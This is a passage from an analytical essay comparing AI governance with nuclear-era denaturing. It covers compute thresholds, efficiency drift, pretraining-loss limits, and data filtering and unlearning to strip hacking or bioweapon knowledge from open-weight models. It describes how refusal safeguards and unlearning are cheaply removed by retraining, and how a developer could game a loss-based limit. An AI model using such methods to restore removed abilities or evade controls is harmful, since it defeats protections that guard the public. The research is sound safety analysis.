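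They also list weaknesses in the comparison. Governments paid for and controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies develop most AI. AI is already in use across the economy, whereas nobody knew in the 1940s what atomic energy would be worth. Anyone could see what a bomb did to Hiroshima, but the risk of an AI accident is subtler and depends more on theory. A country can also detect another's nuclear tests more easily than its AI projects. Finally, this is a single case, and one large shock could have changed how it ended. They therefore advise readers to focus on how the people involved formed beliefs and reacted to information, more than on the outcome. That is good advice for studying denaturing, which had little effect on the outcome.

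*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. These works cover the early development of the technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Critics of such work object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz answers that most of these writers use the comparison to describe rivalry between states more precisely, to learn what would fail, or to get ambitious proposals considered, rather than to copy nuclear policy. On this view, finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself useful.

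Her answer is convincing as far as it goes, but a warning from history depends on an accurate account of what went wrong. Her section on the early atomic years covers secrecy, the brief political opening after the war, and the reasons the Baruch Plan failed, but not denaturing. The omission is understandable, because the negotiations collapsed before anyone could rely on denatured fuel. As a result, this literature contains a lot on why governments refused the plan and little on whether it would have worked if they had accepted.

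*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) comes closest to reviving the 1946 plan. It compares three international arrangements for AI. A regime like the Non-Proliferation Treaty has the strongest precedent, but AI may spread too easily for it to work. Restrictions backed by verification would address more risks, but verification may not be technically possible, and the paper finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. An international monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring but might require states to give up some sovereignty. The paper concludes that it is too soon to tell which arrangement is most feasible.

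The 1946 board expected a monopoly to be easier to police for the same reason, since any plant outside it would be a breach. But no international body could own every spam filter and translation program, so somebody would have to decide which AI work it takes over. The board turned to denaturing when it faced that problem with power stations, and lawmakers facing it with AI have mostly turned to training compute.

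### Why lawmakers count operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a think tank's explainer, compares it to counting how many times the beads move on an abacus. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts text better. A common rule of thumb for this stage is about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

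6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 ≈ 9 × 10^24 operations.

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, which is a large part of the measure's appeal. California law requires officials reviewing the state's definitions to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that a rule will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The California Department of Technology's page on the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, lists these criteria. Compute meets all three fairly well.

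The threshold also has a physical basis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments could check compliance with limits on training because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and developers need thousands of them for the most advanced models. Hatz notes that several proposals treat chips much as nuclear policy treats fissile material.

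Lawmakers care about what a model can do. They use compute, the amount of calculation that went into training it, as a stand-in because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The 1946 board similarly used a fuel's isotopic makeup as a stand-in for whether it could explode.

### The lines in December 2026

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but may contest the presumption. According to Third Way, the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities.

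California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training in which a model learns from rewards). A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. If its annual revenue is also above $500 million, it must publish a report on each frontier model it releases and a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law does not specify how safe a model has to be.

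CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington research institute's comparison of AI laws, traces the high American figures to an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number remained in use. The 20% line for uranium similarly survived after officials dropped the cap on quantity that had made it acceptable. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had also enacted frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

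Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose much lower thresholds. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24. They chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the threshold too high would do far more damage than setting it too low. The ban would cover new models trained with as much computation as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. No government has adopted the proposal, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not yet exist.

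| Rule | Operations | What follows above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Published plans and reports |
| Proposed treaty, lower line | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| Proposed treaty, upper line | 10^24 | Ban |

### How the measure drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, through better model designs, data and training methods. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take, three years from now,

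10^26 / 6^3 = 10^26 / 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23.

Scher and colleagues use an earlier and slower estimate of threefold a year. The choice makes a large difference after a few years:

| Years from now | At threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

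At the faster rate, in about 15 months a developer could match a model that only just counts as a frontier model in California today while staying below the European threshold. In a little over two and a half years, a developer could match it without reaching the level that the proposed treaty would ban.

These are averages, and real progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design that nearly all language models now use, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the threefold rate. A steady decline would give regulators time to adjust, but a sudden drop like that might not. The estimates also describe general ability on tests, and nobody has shown that the computing power needed for every dangerous ability falls at the same pace. Some improvements may work only in large training runs, in which case small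 developers would benefit less than the table implies.

The clearest evidence that a computing-power threshold already misses some frontier models came from a developer. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post by an anonymous user of the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so it covers much the same stages of training as California's definition.

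If so, some of the world's most capable models are not "frontier models" under a law meant to cover the frontier. Lawmakers had reason to expect that such models would cross the threshold. Willison (2025) published a note in March 2025 that Anthropic did not consider its Sonnet 3.7 a 10^26 model but expected future models to be much bigger. Those later models may well have been much bigger, but mostly not by enough to reach the threshold.

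The practical effect in California is smaller than it sounds. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's largest models did exceed 10^26. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer and require it to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks. But the law doesn't require reports on individual models below the line, however capable they are. Drift therefore weakens the duties attached to models before those attached to companies. A company that reached the frontier without ever training a model above the line would escape both.

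Nesov also guesses that one of the smaller Claude models learned partly from a larger one through distillation, a common technique. If a small model gets much of its ability from a large one, the compute used for its own training understates the total compute that produced that ability.

In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe listed openness as one way AI differed from nuclear technology, but that difference has since shrunk. Kaplan writes that AI companies rarely share data of this kind. Until December, outsiders checking whether the 10^26 threshold still covered the leading models had to rely on estimates that were too high, while the companies knew the real numbers. Similarly, in 1946 the figures that would have settled the plutonium question were in government files. Unlike the government, Anthropic volunteered its figures within the year.

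### What drift does to a treaty

A reporting law can miss some models without much harm, but such gaps are more serious for a treaty that relies on monitoring large computers. BackslashN thought the disclosure was bad news for most such proposals. One of them, Plan A, would let researchers publish better training methods, on the assumption that governments would monitor every cluster of chips big enough to use them. If the methods improve quickly, small unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as hoped.

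Nesov was less alarmed. He argued that the important measure is how much compute the dangerous abilities need, which may still be above 10^26 for models like Anthropic's largest. He is right that a model trained with little compute is not necessarily dangerous. But his argument is reassuring only until efficiency gains also bring the compute needed for those abilities below 10^26.

The draft treaty gives a way to estimate how long this might take. It would prohibit anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) outside monitored sites, a collection worth about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about 500 years to do 10^26 operations. They would need a little over two years to do 4.6 × 10^23, the figure after three years of sixfold annual gains. Two more years of such gains would reduce the time to about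 three weeks. These calculations assume that the trend continues and that the methods work on small machines, so they are not a forecast, but they explain why Scher and colleagues worry that ordinary consumer computers could eventually become dangerous.

They propose stopping the gains by banning research on better training methods, though they admit that this is controversial and normally a bad idea. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, and governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. The team thinks this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

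That kind of inspection is demanding because it covers what people think about as well as what machines do. The 1946 board counted keeping track of scientists among the burdens that made inspection unattractive. A compute limit gives lasting protection only if nobody has secretly found a much better way to train models, just as denatured uranium gave a long warning only if nobody had a hidden enrichment plant. Research into better training methods would probably be harder to find than an enrichment plant, because it needs fewer people and less equipment.

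### The case for keeping thresholds

Defenders of a compute threshold see it as a first filter, not a complete test of danger, that spares the great majority of developers further scrutiny and helps officials decide which models to examine. Such a filter can miss some dangerous models and still be useful if something else catches them. The European law provides a backstop by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold, and California's provides a weaker one through the duties it places on companies.

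A compute threshold may also be better at catching the first model with a new ability than at catching later ones, because the first has often been among the largest, and efficiency gains then let others match it with less compute. A threshold can therefore be useful for early warning even though it becomes less useful every year for keeping the ability from spreading. Anthropic's disclosure weakens even the case for early warning, since some of the models below 10^26 did advance the frontier.

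Chips still matter despite drift. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it to run the experiments that lead to better methods. A government that tracks chips would learn something about who can make progress, even if it learned little from the size of one training run.

California's lawmakers anticipated part of the problem. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which records the law's text, includes their finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed. The lawmakers were more candid than the 1946 board was in anything it published about plutonium, but they left the remedy to a later law.

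The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold. To keep covering models of the same ability, a regulator would have to divide it by six every year, which would take it from 10^26 to below 10^24 within three years. Many more developers would then fall under the rules, including some whose models had become ordinary. This is tolerable if developers have to file a report, but much harder to justify if they face a ban.

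### Measuring something else

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a different measure, pretraining loss, in agreements among developers. Pretraining loss is a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, taken after the main stage of training and before reinforcement learning. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who thought this was a better direction than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from efficiency.

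Pachocki published OpenAI's record with the proposal. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the company's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The measurements cover 13 models from one company, on text from its own code, so they are a narrow basis for claims about AI in general. By themselves, they also can't show how much of the change came from efficiency rather than larger training runs. But they suggest that a regulator should be wary of basing a threshold on the average rate of earlier years.

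A threshold based on pretraining loss would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses, but it would miss capability gained after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Anthropic warns has its own alignment problems.

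A developer could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable but have infinite loss, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick at once but might miss a subtler one, and people could disagree in good faith about what counts as cheating. A limit would also let unused improvements accumulate, and a company could then break the agreement and use them, or a rival could steal them. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they think a delay is worth having and that developers could amend the standard as its faults came to light.

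Some American lawmakers have considered thresholds based on spending instead of computing power. A Michigan bill, described in Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. The $5 million test would become less reliable over time, as a compute threshold does, because more efficient training costs less. The $100 million test should stay reliable longer, because companies tend to spend what they save on one model on the next, but it would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

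| Measure | When the developer knows the result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient models |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly before, exactly after the main stage | Gains from later training, and cheating |
| Tests of capability | After training | Abilities the testers fail to bring out |
| Company spending | Before training | Small companies with capable models |

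Capability tests are the closest measure of what lawmakers want to know, but their results arrive late. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that a halt has to come before a model with that ability exists. A rule that combined an early measure with a later test would avoid the worst faults of each, but it would cost more to run, and somebody would have to decide which result prevails when the two conflict.

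### Who can move each line

The 1946 board gave the proposed Authority a permanent duty to re-examine the line between safe and dangerous activities, but never settled who could act on the result. The AI rules differ a good deal on who can do so.

The European law is probably the quickest of the laws to update. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary as technology changes, including when algorithms improve. The Commission does this by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Preparing the act takes longer, but nobody has to pass a new law. The Commission can also bring a single model under the rules by designating it, without changing the threshold.

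In California, only the Legislature can change the definition. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust it by regulation, but lawmakers removed this power, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Instead, the Department of Technology must send the Legislature recommendations by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives no end date for this duty.

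The timetable is slow compared with how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling. The department accepted public comments only until 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure, though its staff can still read the disclosure. If the Legislature acts on the first report in the ordinary way, a new definition would take effect in January 2028, nineteen months after comments closed. At sixfold a year, the compute needed would fall about seventeenfold in that time. The Legislature could act faster by passing an urgent bill with a two-thirds vote. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) expects California's choices in applying the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad, so a delay in California could matter there too.

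California may also come to rely less on the threshold. On 18 November 2026, the governor's office published recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and use, and be able to order emergency shutdowns. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state should also be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. These are proposals, and the governor used the announcement partly to campaign against Washington. If lawmakers adopt them, a company's duties would depend less on how much computing power it used.

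Both laws leave it unclear whether the line should rise or fall over time. California's officials have to keep the definition on models "at the frontier", and the EU's figure is supposed to reflect the state of the art. Suppose the largest developers buy ten times as many chips while efficiency gains cut the computing power needed for today's dangerous abilities to a tenth. Keeping the line at the frontier would mean raising it, but covering every model with those abilities would mean lowering it. The 1946 board did not have this ambiguity because it defined its line by what could contribute to a bomb.

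Under the draft treaty, governments could change the thresholds after it took effect. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, and Scher and colleagues kept the membership small so that the treaty could adapt quickly. Two governments can agree faster than fifty, but either could presumably block a change, and each would suspect the other of seeking changes for its own advantage, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they argued over the veto. A treaty could reduce this problem by lowering the limits automatically each year unless both governments voted to keep them. This would help the limits keep up with gradual technical progress, but not with a sudden advance.

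Lowering a limit on training also doesn't affect models that already exist. Scher and colleagues argue that once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments have to control its use too, which would require more invasive measures.

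## Removing dangerous abilities from AI models before release

A compute threshold determines which models get extra scrutiny but doesn't change the models. Some developers try to build models that lack a dangerous ability but are still useful for ordinary work. This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and alter. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor customers' use and block some of it. It loses that control once it publishes the weights, so any protection has to be in the weights themselves. The 1946 board wanted much the same built-in protection from denatured fuel, which would be used in power stations that other people ran.

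Researchers working on these methods don't seem to have compared them to denaturing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) does draw on nuclear history, but for the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model institution. The comparison is still worth testing because both ideas depend on how hard it is to restore what was removed.

### Ways to make a model ignorant

Most chatbots refuse dangerous requests because their developers trained them to. The dangerous knowledge remains in the model, and a little more training can remove the refusals. Gomes cites researchers who did this to a closed model for less than 20 cents, using its developer's own customisation service.

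Developers have three main methods for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. Data filtering leaves the material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Removal after training, often called unlearning, adjusts a finished model so that it handles a subject badly. One such technique, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal response to text on that subject and is meant to preserve its response to everything else. Developers can also simulate attempts to restore the ability and train the model to resist them.

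Methods for removing dangerous abilities from a finished model have a poor record. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can consistently undo them with at most a few hundred steps of further training (each step is one small adjustment of the model's parameters). TAR, an earlier method designed to resist retraining, struggled to do so and also made the model less fluent. These methods probably fail because late training mostly makes shallow changes and leaves the underlying abilities in place.

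This resembles the denaturing of plutonium, which left the material able to explode but made it perform worse. Filtering is more like diluting uranium, because the ability is absent until somebody works to restore it.

### What the filtering experiments removed

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford, tried to keep a model from learning biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. A first filter looked for listed terms and let through about 92% of the documents. A small language model could then classify the rest, using less than 1% as much computing as training did. In the strictest version, the team skipped this second step and removed every document the first filter had flagged, which was 8.4% of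 the documents in the main stage of training.

It was hard to measure what the models didn't know, because the team found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard four-option multiple-choice test. They therefore used harder versions. When the models couldn't compare the options with each other, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering also lowered scores on ordinary multiple choice, but circuit breaking lowered them slightly more. The team saw no loss on general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension, though they warned that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests miss.

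Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, because a harmless document may contain only a few dangerous sentences. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computing. Filtering whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 as much. The filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions. They were slightly worse at biology, the closest subject they were supposed to keep, and not noticeably worse in other fields.

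Rathi and Radford also found that a model that knows nothing about a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, the model with tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one.

Both experiments dealt with factual knowledge, which probably makes the method look more effective than it is. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language, where other researchers have had mixed results. Hacking is hard to classify because it requires some specialised facts, but much of it is ordinary programming skill used for a bad purpose, and a filter can't remove that skill from a model that people want to use for programming.

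### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the methods applied after training had withstood. Circuit breaking also wore off after further training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles, so a user could undo it by accident. The same training did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

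The team did not oversell the result. They wrote that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount", since anyone equipped to do a hundred can do thousands more at little extra cost. Their own attempt took about 17 hours on two chips. Compared with the original training it was tiny:

300 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.05%.

Somebody who wants the ability back therefore already has nearly all of the training done, much as the owner of reactor fuel already has most of the enrichment done. Good teaching material is harder to get. The collection of documents and test questions the team used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection might be much harder to put together. Nobody has measured how the quality of the material affects the result.

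A simpler weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer, the filtered ones did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination the team tried worked when they both retrained the model and supplied the text. They point out that a person who can find the text could also just read it, in which case the model adds little. That is a fair point about a quiz, but it is less reassuring for a model that can look things up and then carry out a long task by itself.

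The team also tried training models on false biology. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because even false biology taught them how such questions work.

The largest unknown is whether these results hold for much larger models. Rathi and Radford found that, in their largest models, undoing a common unlearning method took one thirteenth as much retraining as undoing token removal, and that the gap widened with model size. But they also found that larger models of every kind needed less retraining in proportion to their original training. The leading open-weight models have hundreds of times as many parameters as any model in these experiments, so both trends would have to continue far beyond the sizes tested for the results to carry over.

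### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI tried something similar on a model that people wanted to use. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. During development, Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to break into software kept rising as it trained, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced the ability to security-related text in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts.

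The comparison used Moonshot's in-house test, in which a model has to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software and gets three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores for the other models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
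| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The released model fails twice as often as the uncut version, 19% of the time against 9.5%, which sounds like a real handicap. But further training would have added 57.2 points to K3's score, and the cuts took back 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. An attacker can also try more than three times. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the number of attempts the released model needs to reach 90.5% would be

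3 × ln(0.095) / ln(0.19) ≈ 4.3,

so a fourth or fifth attempt would make up for the cuts. (Attempts aren't really independent. Some tasks may be beyond the released model however often it tries, and in that case the cuts achieve more than this suggests.)

The modest effect isn't surprising. Much of hacking is coding, an ability Moonshot wanted to keep. The company also made its cuts late. Its launch post on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, so the cuts could affect only what the model learned after K3, and K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, were not trained on the forbidden material at any stage.

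What did the reduction secure? Moonshot told reporters that it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On its own test it met that aim with room to spare, because the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it. For the same reason, the gain in safety is even smaller than 9.5 points. An attacker who wants the best free tool can download DeepSeek's model, and so loses only the 4.8 points between 85.7% and 90.5%. (Moonshot may have had legal reasons for caution too. A week earlier China had proposed export controls on AI tools that write malware or find software flaws.)

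Moonshot's aim is also relative, since it promises only to stay behind the best closed models at hacking, whereas the 1946 board set an absolute standard for safe activities. As those closed models improve, an open model can become more dangerous every year without breaking that promise. A closed model with the same ability is less dangerous, because its owner can still watch for misuse.

Government tests give a better idea of which abilities remained. NIST, the US standards agency, published a joint American and British evaluation in which the older K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network. The strongest American models averaged 28.5. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. K3.1 Pro did much better. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it had matched Anthropic's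 model, which dates from June, on three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model finished AISI's hardest network.

AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, five months after Mythos 5, so the cuts did not leave it further behind than usual, though it might have been closer without them. AISI values the gap as advance notice of what will soon be available without a closed developer's protections. This gap is AI's closest equivalent to the board's warning time, and filtering could lengthen it. A cut that only makes an attacker try a couple more times probably doesn't lengthen it by much.

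### The comparison with denatured fuel

| | Diluted uranium | Denatured plutonium | Filtered open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful function lost | Little | Little | Little in general, more in neighbouring subjects |
| Cost of reversal | An enrichment plant | None, for a bomb of about a kiloton | Specialist material and some computing |
| Time needed | Weeks to years | No time for separation | Unknown for large models; over 17 hours of computing for a small one |
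| Would anyone notice? | Perhaps, if the plant is large | Only the taking of the fuel | Probably not |

Uranium's clearest advantage over AI is that dilution makes it unusable in a bomb but barely affects its use in a power station. Dangerous knowledge can rarely be separated so cleanly from useful knowledge. K3.1 Pro did remain very good at programming, scoring 65.7% on a test of coding agents against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations find and fix flaws in their own software, especially old programs that nobody reviews. Defenders need most of the skills that the company tried to remove. The with-and-without comparison that Maier describes measures how much weaker the model became at attack, and defenders would want the same measurement for fixing flaws.

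Reversing dilution requires an enrichment plant, which few countries have. Restoring knowledge to a filtered model requires computers, which anyone can rent, and the specialist material, which is the only real obstacle. That obstacle matters less for K3.1 Pro, because a user who is content with 81% doesn't need to restore anything, just as denatured plutonium can be used in a bomb without reversing the denaturing.

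Seventeen hours is a minimum for one small model, since the filtered models were still resistant when the experiment ended. Gathering the material would probably take longer than the computing. Without a similar experiment on a large model, nobody can say whether the whole job would take days or months.

The work would be hard to detect. A secret enrichment plant needs a building, special equipment and a supply of uranium, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used two chips, far fewer than the 16 that the draft treaty on AI training would leave unmonitored. Work on the largest models is harder to hide because it takes more chips. At one byte per parameter, K3.1 Pro's weights fill about 2.8 terabytes, so holding them would take roughly 20 of the chips that the team used. Monitoring under the treaty might detect that many chips, but the treaty is only a proposal, and today a customer can rent them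 from a cloud company.

### What copying changes

The analogy to denaturing fails most badly once someone has restored a removed ability. A government that enriches one tonne of diluted uranium has to do the same work again for the next tonne, and its neighbour has to build its own plant. Model weights are files, so once one person has restored the ability and posted the result, everyone else can download it. If the work cost $200,000 and a thousand people used the result, the cost would be $200 per person. A barrier that would stop 999 people out of a thousand is valuable for uranium but much less so for weights, because the remaining person can supply the others.

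The publisher can't take the files back either. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's finding that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies" of a published model. An Authority recalling denatured plutonium would have known which governments held it and how much each had, but nobody has a list of the people who downloaded K3.1 Pro. A developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep their copies.

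Published weights therefore have to withstand every method of alteration that anyone invents later. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on what a more skilful attacker could do. The owner of a hosted model can respond to a new attack by changing the safeguards the same day. The Authority could also have tightened its rules when bomb-makers found better methods, though with difficulty. AISI warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models, as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

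The order of events matters because releasing a model's weights cannot be undone. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, so it had nearly two weeks in which it could still have withheld them. AISI published its results about a month after that deadline. Nothing in them suggests that Moonshot should have withheld the weights by its own standard, but a much worse finding would have come too late to affect the release. If a developer hosted a model long enough for outside tests before releasing the weights, it might lose some goodwill over the weeks of delay, but it could still act on the results.

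### The case for publishing anyway

Open weights have benefits that hosted models can't fully match. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to special tasks, open collaboration and several kinds of safety research. This research includes work like *Deep Ignorance*, whose models anyone can now study. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, stresses access. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer the chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI clusters. Most governments will never train a leading model, so they can either adapt somebody else's weights or send their data to a foreign company.

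Gomes also argues that restriction moves the risk elsewhere, because people who lose legal access turn to unsupervised channels. The evidence for this is mostly about hardware, such as a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips within eight months. It shows that determined buyers get around controls, but not that misuse would be as common if the strongest weights were unavailable, since smugglers would still need a model to run on the chips. Gomes would rather build checks into the chips. This would at least put the control where people alter or run models, but chips already in use would lack the checks and remain a problem for years.

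Filtering is worth doing even if it doesn't stop everyone. It costs little, its effect lasts through ordinary use, and it stops people who have bad intentions but no expertise or patience, who may well be most would-be misusers. Diluting uranium is also a partial barrier, but it works alongside limits on who can enrich. Open-weight models have no equivalent to those limits, so developers should expect less from filtering.

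They can also describe the barrier honestly. The press exaggerated denaturing in 1946 partly because the board had published so little about it. Moonshot published its figures, which show that the new model solves more than twice as many of the tasks as the old one, despite headlines about reduced hacking skills. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same with-and-without comparison. The comparison would be more useful if it also measured what defenders lost and how much work it takes to restore the ability.
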